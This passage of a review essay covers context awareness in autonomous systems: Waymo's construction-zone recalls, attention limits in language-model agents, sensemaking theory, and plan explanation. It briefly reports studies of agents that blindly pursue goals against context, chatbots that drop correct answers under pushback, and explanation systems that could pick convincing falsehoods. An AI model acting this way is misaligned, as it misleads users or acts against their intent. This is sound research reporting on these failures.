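Waymo's cars had more persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding another hazard, or both.

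Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on 3,871 cars and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also slowed a car down when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

This didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another car tried to get past a rolling road block on Interstate 280.

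California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV announced it six days later in an email citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states too. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

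Eleven incidents in under six weeks is few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, though only some of those miles are on freeways. But road workers have little protection, and the cars all run much the same software. Seven cars made a similar mistake on one day in May, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo finished updating the cars for the second recall on 6 November.

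### What the two hard cases demand

In a rolling road block, or traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This creates a gap in the traffic where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. Hogan had never heard of the practice before he moved to California, and the first one he met confused him. But he guessed from the lights and the swerving that the officer didn't want anyone to pass, so he slowed down and stayed behind.

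A car in his position first has to select what is relevant. An empty lane and a 65 mph speed limit normally mean that it can go, and both are still there during a road block. At the junction, the red light is in plain view, while the officer's arm is a small moving shape among many. The car has to detect the arm and give it more weight than the light. Waymo's account of the May incidents suggests that this weighing can fail even when detection works, since some of the cars may have registered the cones but treated another hazard as more urgent.

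The car also has to recognise who has authority. Hogan asks what happens if the person who waves a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A uniform is good evidence but not essential, because road workers and firefighters direct traffic as well. The car can stop for almost anyone who seems to be asking, because wrongly obeying a stop usually does little harm, but it needs much better evidence before crossing on red. At the road block, the marked patrol cars make authority easier to recognise, but nobody gives the car an instruction, so it has to infer one from how the police are driving.

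An officer's order can also still apply when the officer is out of sight. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If the software treated the order as valid only while the officer was visible, a passing van would have cancelled it. A human driver would assume that the officer was still standing behind the van. This is hard to turn into a rule because the driver would drop that assumption if the officer got into a car and left.

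School buses have caused a similar problem even without an obstruction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether Waymo's fix had failed, because most of the known violations happened after the fix.

Predicting consequences is hardest when they depend on someone's intentions. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the video from Interstate 280, in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. The officers close the gap, and the car settles back into the line. A system that used only the patrol cars' speed and direction could have predicted that the gap would stay open. To predict that it would close, the system would need some idea of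 why the police were there. With that idea, it could also predict that people might be working on the road beyond, believing it was empty.

Hogan's confusion was useful because it made him cautious. Low confidence could make a car cautious too, but a car that fails to recognise a construction zone may classify it as an ordinary lane with high confidence. Waymo tried to address this in its June update by making the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. The autumn incidents suggest that the car didn't detect possible zones often enough, or didn't change its driving enough when it did.

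The cautious response also depends on the situation. Following the car in front is a good response to a road block, but stopping abruptly on an open freeway could cause a crash. During the San Francisco blackout, cars that waited for confirmation blocked the streets.

Finally, the car has to take in facts that only people have. Its cameras can't show it the debris a mile ahead that explains the road block. People can tell the company about planned closures, and Waymo's June changes included better identification of planned construction zones. For emergencies, California adopted new rules in April 2026, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials can send a company an electronic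 request to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

That should work well for a large fire, which stays roughly where it is. It suits a road block much less well, because the closed area moves along the freeway and the block may be over in minutes. An officer who has just stepped into a junction also has no time to contact Waymo. In both cases, the car can get the message only from a person's behaviour on the road.

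### Can a list of context variables ever be complete?

Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, collect differences that ordinary people might see between humans and machines. One is that humans respond to "innumerable explicit and tacit inputs" to which a typical machine is blind. Suchman's and Dourish's work suggests a more exact argument that designers can't fix this with a longer list:

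1. A system bases its decisions on a finite list of variables, which its designers chose before anyone used it.
2. Which facts bear on a decision depends on what people are doing at the time.
3. Whatever is on the list, people can do something that makes an unlisted fact decisive.
4. So for every list, there is some situation in which the system can't be relied on to decide correctly.

The last step is easy to prove. Let L(s) be the values of the listed variables in situation s, and let f be the rule that turns them into an action. Suppose situations s₁ and s₂ differ only in an unlisted fact. Then

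L(s₁) = L(s₂), so f(L(s₁)) = f(L(s₂))

The system does the same thing in s₁ and s₂, so if it should hold back in s₁ and overtake in s₂, it gets one of them wrong, whatever rule it uses. For example, a car whose list contains the position and speed of every vehicle, but not which ones belong to the police, can't tell a rolling road block from a drunk driver wandering between lanes. The robot that had no feature for the laptop had the same problem with its owner's push.

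The third premise seems true, but it doesn't imply that such situations are common. A copier could probably have had a list good enough for almost everyone. But a large fleet of cars would often encounter even rare gaps. If an unlisted fact became decisive once in a million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter one about every other day.

Defenders of machine learning can reject the first premise. A neural network that takes in camera images or text needs no list of variables, because training determines which patterns affect its output. Nobody at the company has to anticipate weaving patrol cars if the training data contains enough examples of them. This is a good reply to the claim that context awareness requires engineers to write everything down.

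It doesn't fully answer the argument, because a similar premise can replace the first one. A network can distinguish only the situations that its inputs and training allow it to. The proof then works as before, with L(s) as the network's internal description of the scene. Debris beyond the next bend isn't in the image. A weaving patrol car is in the image, but a network that has rarely encountered one may represent it as slow traffic. The robots that carried on with their first task after Chen and colleagues changed the instruction had received the new words, but little in their training had required them to use those words. Waymo's software also relies heavily on learned networks, and it had trouble with closed lanes both before and after the June update.

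In this form, though, the argument applies to people too. Hogan's sight and memory are limited, and he didn't know what a traffic break was. He managed by drawing on what he knew about police in general and by slowing down, which gave him time to see more. A machine with an incomplete picture could do both, so the argument doesn't prove that machines must do worse than people, though it is a good reason to give them ways of finding out more.

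### In the window but not in use

Language-model agents make it possible to test whether a system uses a fact it certainly has. Suppose the traveller's calendar contains the entry "Collect Marta from nursery, Monday 6 pm". This entry rules out the Monday evening flight to Lisbon, although it mentions neither flights nor Lisbon. If the agent has loaded the calendar, the entry is in its context window but may not affect the booking.

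Most language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Each time the model produces a token, it gives every earlier token j a score sⱼ for how useful that token is at this point, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all the tokens)

Suppose the nursery entry is a single token with a score of 5 and every other token scores 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the entry gets 148/248, or 60%, of the weight if there are 100 other tokens, but only about 1.5% if there are 10,000. Real models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn larger gaps between scores, so a fact can still stand out in a long text. But the entry gets a high score only if the model connects a nursery with a flight.

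Modarressi and colleagues tested this kind of connection in *NoLiMa* (2025). They hid a sentence in a long text, for example that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question and the sentence share no important words, so the model has to know which city the opera house is in. They tested 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At only 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

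Newer models probably do better. However, the test was easier than the traveller's problem in one respect, because the question told the model to look for something about Dresden, while nobody has asked the Lisbon agent about nurseries.

*Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness* (Shayegani et al., 2025) used 90 desktop tasks to test whether agents pursue a goal even when the user's request is ambiguous or impossible, or when something in the surroundings makes it a bad idea. Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the agents did so 80.8% of the time on average. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

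Their account of the causes is more informative. Some agents concentrated on how to carry out the request and never considered whether they should. Others acted against their own written reasoning, much like the agent in Zou and colleagues' 2026 experiments that acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the form. Telling agents to consider the context first reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

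Facts that only the user knows pose another difficulty because they often arrive late. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested models on complete requests that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they got everything at once. They often guessed at the missing details, answered too early, and then relied on that answer after the user had supplied the real details.

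It would help if models could tell when a detail is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't have answered directly, some of which left out necessary information while others rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning, which generally improves performance on hard problems, made models 24% worse at abstaining on average.

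## Sensemaking: finding and replacing an explanation

At his first rolling road block, Hogan needed an explanation for the officer's swerving before he could tell which facts mattered. Sensemaking is finding such an explanation, testing it, and replacing it if it fails. A machine that does this well can correct some of its own wrong ideas. Otherwise a person has to find and correct them, which is often the hardest part of steering.

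### From cues to hypotheses

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, described seven properties of sensemaking in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995). People interpret events in ways that suit their identity, and other people influence their interpretations. They look back on what has already happened, and they partly create the situation by acting in it. The process never quite stops. People start from a few cues they pick out and look for a story plausible enough to act on, even if it isn't accurate. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) applied these properties to people who use machine learning. They predicted, for example, that someone who has a plausible explanation for a model's output won't look for the accurate one.

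Researchers who build software for analysts use "sensemaking" more narrowly. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (Russell, Stefik and colleagues, 1993) defines it as searching for a representation and encoding data in it to answer task-specific questions. For example, a traveller might list flights by price, realise that this doesn't help, and switch to a timeline that ends with arrival at the conference.

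Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card (2005) studied intelligence analysts and described their work as two connected loops. In the foraging loop, an analyst searches for sources, puts anything promising in a "shoebox", and copies the useful passages into an evidence file. In the sensemaking loop, she arranges the evidence in a structure such as a timeline, forms a hypothesis, and prepares to present it. She can also work backwards, for example by returning to the shoebox with a new hypothesis to find a document she had ignored. This describes well how information moves, but is less specific about how she realises that a hypothesis is wrong.

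### A frame under strain

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) set out the data-frame theory in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*. A frame is the explanation that currently organises the data, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. According to Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, people fit data into a frame and fit a frame around the data. The frame guides the search for more data, so two people with different frames can look at the same scene and collect different facts.

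*Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) illustrates this with a simulated medical emergency. In a training exercise, 39 anaesthesia residents each took over the care of a computer-controlled mannequin, which represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. The ventilator couldn't get enough air into her lungs, and her oxygen was slowly falling. Several diagnoses were plausible, but there was evidence against all but one: mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube.

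Suppose a doctor first diagnoses bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. This diagnosis is her frame, and she uses it to decide which data matter. She listens for wheezing and treats the high pressure needed to push air in as a sign of tight airways. She elaborates the frame by checking whether the patient has asthma.

She then gives a drug that relaxes the airways, and nothing improves. This result casts doubt on the frame. She can question the frame by asking whether bronchospasm explains what she is seeing. She can preserve it by deciding that the spasm is severe and the drug needs longer, which is sometimes true. Or she can compare it with a rival, such as a blocked tube, and look for a test that would give different results for each. For example, a thin suction catheter should slide through a clear tube but stop in a blocked one.

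The catheter stops, so she replaces the frame and reinterprets the old data. The high pressure came from the tube, not the lungs. She clears or changes the tube, and the patient recovers.

Some invented numbers show why the choice of test matters so much. Suppose she starts out 80% sure of bronchospasm and gives a blocked tube the other 20%. The drug fails in 30% of bronchospasms and always fails with a blocked tube. After the failure,

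probability of bronchospasm = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = 55%

She could try a second dose. But a spasm that resisted one dose will probably resist another, say 80% of the time, so a second failure would lower the probability of bronchospasm only to 49%. If the catheter stops in 2% of bronchospasms and 90% of blocked tubes, trying it after the first dose and finding that it stops would lower the probability to under 3%.

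This calculation leaves out the hardest part, thinking of the blocked tube at all. If it isn't among her hypotheses, its probability is zero, and no result can raise it. The robot with no feature for the laptop was stuck for the same reason.

The residents' behaviour fell into four patterns. Stalled doctors couldn't put together a diagnosis, so they did nothing and learned nothing. Fixated doctors quickly settled on one, repeated the same treatment, and took the results as further support for it. Diagnostic vagabonds, as Rudolph called them, thought of many diagnoses but hardly tested any. Adaptive doctors worked through the treatments and tests for a diagnosis step by step, and turned to another when these failed.

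Earlier researchers had mostly recommended that fixated people consider more alternatives. The vagabonds considered plenty and still didn't find the blocked tube, so considering alternatives helps little unless people also test them. Rudolph, in *Into the big muddy and out again*, attributed the failures more to limits in reflection, communication and the ability to catch one's own errors than to a lack of technical knowledge.

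Morrison and colleagues also built a computer model of how acting, interpreting cues and thinking of new diagnoses affect one another. After certain points in the model, improving one of these no longer makes up for weaknesses in the others. This is more a hypothesis about doctors than a finding, but it fits the LivePlan experiments, where early advice also seemed to matter.

### Awareness, prediction and explanation

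Situation awareness is a state of understanding, while sensemaking is the process that produces and repairs it. A fixated doctor may feel that her awareness is excellent.

Sensemaking is also different from prediction. Bronchospasm and a blocked tube both make the patient's oxygen fall, so a monitor could forecast the next five minutes perfectly without distinguishing between them. But the effect of giving the drug or changing the tube depends on the cause, and a doctor has to know that effect to choose a treatment.

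A frame is an explanation, but people also use "explanation" for an account that somebody gives afterwards. The fixated doctor could give a fluent account of this kind, and a language model can also explain its answer well without having considered another.

Decision-making means choosing among possible actions. In *Machine Learning Based Decision-Making*, Li, Namvar and colleagues (2024) say it usually follows sensemaking, though a decision with confusing results can start sensemaking again.

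### Five tests for a machine

The data-frame theory suggests five things a machine should be able to do. Suppose the Lisbon agent assumes the traveller has to attend her conference in person, and an email arrives with a video link "for all attendees". The organisers may have moved the conference online, or they may just be offering video as an extra.

| Ability | A test on the Lisbon agent |
|---|---|
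| Notice what doesn't fit | Put the email in her inbox, and see whether the agent mentions it before buying a ticket |
| Hold rival frames | See whether it keeps both possibilities open, perhaps by holding a seat without paying |
| Say what would change its mind | Ask what would make it stop looking for flights, then supply exactly that |
| Drop a frame | Confirm that the conference is online, and check whether it still books a hotel |
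| Adopt a frame from a person | Tell it that the conference is online, sometimes falsely, and see whether it checks |

Experiments on language models cover all five, though none was designed around the theory and most used models that are now old.

Language models often detect that something is wrong without acting on it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made questions unanswerable by removing a necessary fact. Reasoning models often flagged early on that something might be missing, but kept reasoning at great length instead of stopping to point it out. This fits the AbstentionBench result that extra training in reasoning made models worse at declining to answer. False alarms are also a problem, which is why LivePlan used simple rules for detection.

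Medicine provides the best evidence on rival frames. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which a doctor or a model starts with a short summary and has to ask for every further fact and test. OpenAI's o3 model got about 79% right by itself. The researchers then had it play a panel of five doctors, including one who kept a ranked list of diagnoses, one who chose tests that would separate them, and one who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis. With the panel, o3 got 80% right and spent about 70% less on tests. A version that spent more reached 85.5%. So o3 was already good at these cases, and the explicit rivals mostly helped it avoid tests that wouldn't help settle the diagnosis.

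One case involved a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics and ordered brain scans. With the panel, it considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital and asked about them. Practising doctors averaged 20% on the benchmark, but they were generalists and weren't allowed to look anything up, so the comparison overstates the machine's advantage over doctors.

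The same model did less well at judging how much a single new fact should matter. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on exam questions that propose a diagnosis, add a finding, and ask whether the diagnosis has become more or less likely, on a scale from −2 to +2. Each answer was scored by how many experts on a panel had given it. The best model was again o3, with 68%, about as good as many medical students but not as good as senior residents. Reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often and rarely rated a finding as making no difference, a habit that would lead a doctor to drop good diagnoses as well as bad ones.

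Models have trouble identifying what would change their decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked models to make a prediction from a short list of facts, then change the facts just enough to reverse it. The models usually made far larger changes than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, they changed too little to reverse the prediction. An agent with this weakness might tell the traveller that it would stop looking for flights if the venue burned down, which doesn't help her find the smaller changes that would also stop the search.

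Models can hold on to an answer because it is their own. In a 2025 study by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, a model chose between two options, received advice from another model, and chose again. When it could see its first answer, it changed its answer less often than when the researchers hid it, although the evidence was the same. However, it also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer, and more than it gave to advice that agreed. Answer-target anchoring in search agents is likewise a failure to drop a frame. The self-doubt of interrupted reasoning models, by contrast, is closer to the vagabonds' problem, because these models never settled on a frame.

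Most chatbots adopt a person's frame easily, often too easily. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots mathematical and medical questions and then argued against their answers. The chatbots changed their answers in 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% they gave up a right answer. The traveller can therefore probably persuade her agent that the conference is online. Getting it to check the website when she has misread the email is harder.

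Newer models would surely score higher on most of these tests. But stubbornness and suggestibility need different remedies, and training a model to give way more easily could reduce stubbornness by increasing suggestibility. A good test should therefore include cases where the model ought to keep its frame.

### Weighing hypotheses instead of recommending one

A machine that is unreliable at sensemaking might still help a person do it. Most decision-support systems recommend an answer and perhaps explain it. In a 2023 paper, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, argued that this gives a user who had a different idea little choice but to accept or reject the recommendation. He proposed evaluative AI, in which the person considers several hypotheses and the system shows the evidence for and against each without recommending one.

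Miller's proposal left open how a system should do this, and how it should respond when the user disagrees with its evidence. Zheng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making*, start by writing the data-frame theory as a procedure. A function f extracts a set of evidence E from the raw information, another function retrieves a set of hypotheses 𝓗, and a third, s, scores from 0 to 1 how well each hypothesis H explains the evidence. The search can end when

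highest s(E, H) among the hypotheses ≥ δ

where δ is a threshold for accepting a hypothesis. If none reaches it, the person and the machine look for more evidence, more hypotheses or both.

The procedure is clear enough to build, but it leaves out some of the theory. Klein's frames determine what people look for, whereas here the evidence depends on the raw information and not on the current hypothesis. The formulas also only add evidence and hypotheses and never remove them. A fixated doctor would satisfy the procedure because she would soon be confident enough to stop.

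The prototype partly makes up for this by letting the user change the evidence and the diagnoses. It helps dermatologists diagnose skin cancer and runs on a concept bottleneck model with seven concepts, such as streaks and the pattern of pigment. It lists the evidence the model found beside the image of the lesion, with a heatmap showing where. A dermatologist can correct this evidence, as with any concept bottleneck model. She can also mark a suspicious area, and the system suggests what it might be. The system lists supporting and contradicting evidence under each diagnosis, with blue dots for items she has confirmed and grey dots for the rest. She can also drag in a diagnosis that the system didn't suggest.

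The system chooses its suggestions by conformal prediction. The simplest version runs the model on past cases with known diagnoses and sets a cutoff that the true diagnosis's score passes in, say, 90% of them. For a new image, the system lists every diagnosis that scores above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives 0.55 to a harmless mole, 0.30 to melanoma and less than 0.1 to everything else, the dermatologist sees two suggestions. A difficult image produces a longer list, which is a sensible way to express doubt. But the 90% applies to cases like the past ones, and may not hold after she edits the evidence.

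Zheng and colleagues presented the prototype as a proof of concept, before any dermatologist had tried it. They expect it to reduce overreliance and mental effort, but have not yet tested this with participants. Mental effort could easily increase, since weighing evidence for three diagnoses takes longer than reading one recommendation. Rudolph's findings on vagabonds also suggest a longer list of hypotheses could do harm unless the system helps the user test them. In the operating theatre, for example, the most useful suggestion would have been to try the suction catheter.

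### Displays that show when the machine is wrong

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers more general advice in fourteen rules of thumb for designing systems that work with people, condensed from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs. After revisions, thirteen others each used the rules to rate two technologies and commented on the wording, which led to more revisions.

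One of the rules is to put data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm repeatedly, because the alarm is based on the frame that a slow heart means trouble. A display that includes the patient's normal rate makes it obvious that the alarm is set wrongly, so a nurse can reject that frame.

Another rule is that a display should reveal when the machine has misunderstood the world, even if the machine can't detect this itself. The display can do this by showing the machine's interpretation next to the data it came from. If a car has classified a closed lane as open, a remote assistant needs to see the picture of traffic cones as well as the label "open lane" to tell that something is wrong.

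Jalaeian and colleagues also advise designers to make a system no more assertive than necessary. Their scale runs from doing nothing, through displaying and recommending, to taking control. Any system that filters information or draws inferences counts as at least moderately assertive. That includes evaluative AI, because it selects the evidence that the dermatologist sees first, even if it doesn't recommend a diagnosis.

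The practitioners' comments are good evidence that designers can understand and apply the rules, but not that people make better sense of a situation with a system that follows them. Jalaeian and colleagues call for tests of whether the rules work in practice.

### Whether a machine can do more than assist

If Weick is right that sensemaking depends on identity and on other people, a machine may be unable to do it. It has no career or colleagues, and it doesn't have to live with the result. The doctor in the training exercise has taken over from someone else, so questioning the breathing tube may also mean questioning a colleague's work. Whether she does depends partly on how she sees herself and on how the people in the room will react.

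Frames can also come from a culture. In 2002, American peacekeepers in Kosovo removed the armoured escort from a bus that took Serb students to college, and daily passengers fell from at least 60 to about 10. The Americans had tried to reassure the students by demonstrating their aerial surveillance, but the students' mothers were deciding who took the bus. The Americans were slow to realise this because they assumed that college students make such decisions themselves.

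*Sensemaking AI* (Comes, 2026) builds a research programme on this view. Comes argues that people in a complicated crisis work out together what the problem is and what they want, rather than starting with fixed objectives, so a system that optimises for a preset target cuts this process short. After reviewing 101 articles on human-centred AI, she concluded that the field tends to neglect time pressure, moral dilemmas and shifting groups of people. She proposes research on automation that leaves room for different interpretations, on how networks of people and machines can stay under collective control, and on how values change as people's understanding changes. Her proposal is a research agenda, so there isn't yet a system to test.

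The objection is strongest when people are deciding what they want. Someone had to decide whether saving money on escorts mattered more than the students' sense of safety, and the people who would ride the bus had a claim to be heard that no machine has. Who has the right to decide doesn't depend on how clever the machine is. The objection is much weaker for the breathing tube, because a suction catheter stops at a mucus plug whoever is holding it. A machine that proposed the test and revised its diagnosis would have done what the data-frame theory describes.

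The word "assist" also understates the machine's part. Comes points out that systems that filter and rank information already shape what people treat as important. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* goes further and treats sensemaking as spread across people and time. On that view, a machine can be part of the process without having an identity of its own.

The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment were more likely to keep an answer when they could see that they had given it, even though they had no reputation to protect. The lack of an identity might still help a machine replace an explanation, because a doctor can find it embarrassing to drop a diagnosis she has defended in front of colleagues.

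## The gap between human and machine reasoning, and ways to narrow it

A person and a machine can each have a sensible explanation of a situation and still disagree about what to do. They may have different information, concepts, goals or ways of drawing conclusions. These differences make up the reasoning gap, and correcting one often leaves the others unchanged.

### Four causes of one disagreement

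Suppose the Lisbon agent proposes the flight that lands at 9:10 on Tuesday, and the traveller thinks this is too late for a conference that opens at ten.

The traveller and her agent may have a knowledge gap. Suppose the agent has read on the conference website that the opening has moved to eleven, but she doesn't know this. If she orders an earlier flight, the agent books it, and she gets up at three in the morning for nothing. The agent followed her instruction, but she based it on an outdated opening time. When she knows something the agent doesn't, as with the passport queue, she can close the gap by telling it in a single sentence.

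She and the agent may have a concept gap. She wants to arrive rested, but the agent ranks flights only by price, arrival time and number of stops. When she says she wants to be fresh for the opening, the agent treats this as a request for an earlier arrival, the closest criterion it has, and picks a flight that leaves at five. The robot with no feature for the laptop made the same kind of mistake when it learned to carry the cup higher.

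An inference gap is harder to spot. Suppose, ignoring the passport queue, that she and the agent have the same facts: the venue is 40 minutes from the airport, and the flight was on time on nine of the last ten days and 50 minutes late on the other. The agent plans with the average delay of five minutes and predicts she will reach the venue by 9:55. She sees a one-in-ten chance of missing the opening. If she points out that the flight was late again today, the average rises to about nine minutes, and the agent still predicts she will arrive by 9:59. More facts won't help much, because the agent's mistake is planning for the average.

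With a goal gap, the agent is mainly trying to save money, so when the traveler refuses the flight, it offers the next cheapest, which lands at 9:20. Each refusal removes one option but doesn't change the agent's preference for cheap flights, so she may lose patience before it offers one that suits her.

All four look to her like a flight at the wrong time. Most methods for narrowing the reasoning gap deal with only one or two of them.

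### The smallest explanation that works

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) focused on knowledge. A planning system usually explains itself by showing that its plan is correct according to its own model, meaning its description of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. This doesn't help much if the person has a different model. They proposed that the system look for the differences between the two models and tell the person just enough of them to make the plan look right.

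Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Fetch can topple over if it drives with its arm out, so it has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before moving. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, put down the block. The person watching doesn't know any of this and thinks three steps are enough. If she could give orders, she would probably tell the robot to skip the tuck.

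Her model differs from the robot's in three ways. The table shows what happens if the robot tells her about each one separately.

| What the robot tells her | The best plan, as she sees it | How the robot's plan looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | One step too long |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, lower torso, move, put down | Impossible, since she thinks tucking only affects the arm |
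| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | The best possible |

The last fact is enough by itself, so it is the explanation. In general, if π is the machine's plan and H is the person's model, the machine looks for the smallest set of changes E for which

cost of π in (H + E) = cost of the cheapest plan in (H + E)

Every change in E must come from the machine's own model. Without that rule, the machine could pick the most convincing falsehood, a possibility that Chakraborti and colleagues raise.

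The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose she later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still thinks that tucking affects only the arm, so the robot's plan now seems to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation avoids this by telling her both that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso. Once she knows those two facts, nothing else she could learn about the robot's model would make its plan look wrong.

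How much this saves depends on the problem. The researchers made artificial human models by randomly deleting parts of the machine's model. In problems about a planetary rover, the two models differed in ten ways, and one or two changes were enough. In delivery problems, they differed in five ways, and the person needed to hear four or all five. The search can also be slow. The hardest problems in one test took about 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

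No people took part in those tests, and the method assumes that the machine already has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person is as good at planning as the machine. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there can be several equally short explanations, and that users don't value them equally. An agent built on a language model also has no written list of what each action requires, so something would have to produce one before the search could start.

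The more serious problem for steering is that the explanations change only the person's model, not the machine's. If the agent wrongly believes that the airline is on strike on Tuesday, the smallest explanation for a Monday flight is "There is a strike on Tuesday", and a traveller who doesn't know better will be persuaded. But if she has just heard that the airline and the union have settled, she knows what to correct. Chakraborti and colleagues allow a person to respond to an explanation by arguing for a change to the machine's model. A short explanation is useful even when it is wrong, because it shows the person which facts the disagreement depends on.

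Sometimes a person would rather test an alternative than hear about the machine's model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why not fly on Tuesday?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The traveller can then compare the original plan with one that satisfies the constraint. The system doesn't have to guess what she believes, and if she prefers the new plan, she has already steered the machine's decision by asking the question.

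### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A list of missing facts helps only if the person has the concepts to understand them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can nevertheless be found in its trained network. It might also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some and teach them to four of the world's best players.

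AlphaZero searches through possible moves and replies and chooses the line of play it rates highest. At each position along a line, a layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared these numbers on the chosen line with those on lines AlphaZero had rejected, and looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, for which

v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. Suppose z is (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) on the rejected one. Then v = (0, 1, 0) works, because it gives 5 for the chosen line and 1 for the other. Whatever the second number measures, it may be part of the reason for the choice. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

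This produces a huge number of candidates, and many will be well known or apply to only one position. The researchers searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Finally, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both filters.

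The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. Each tried to solve about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

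| Player (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
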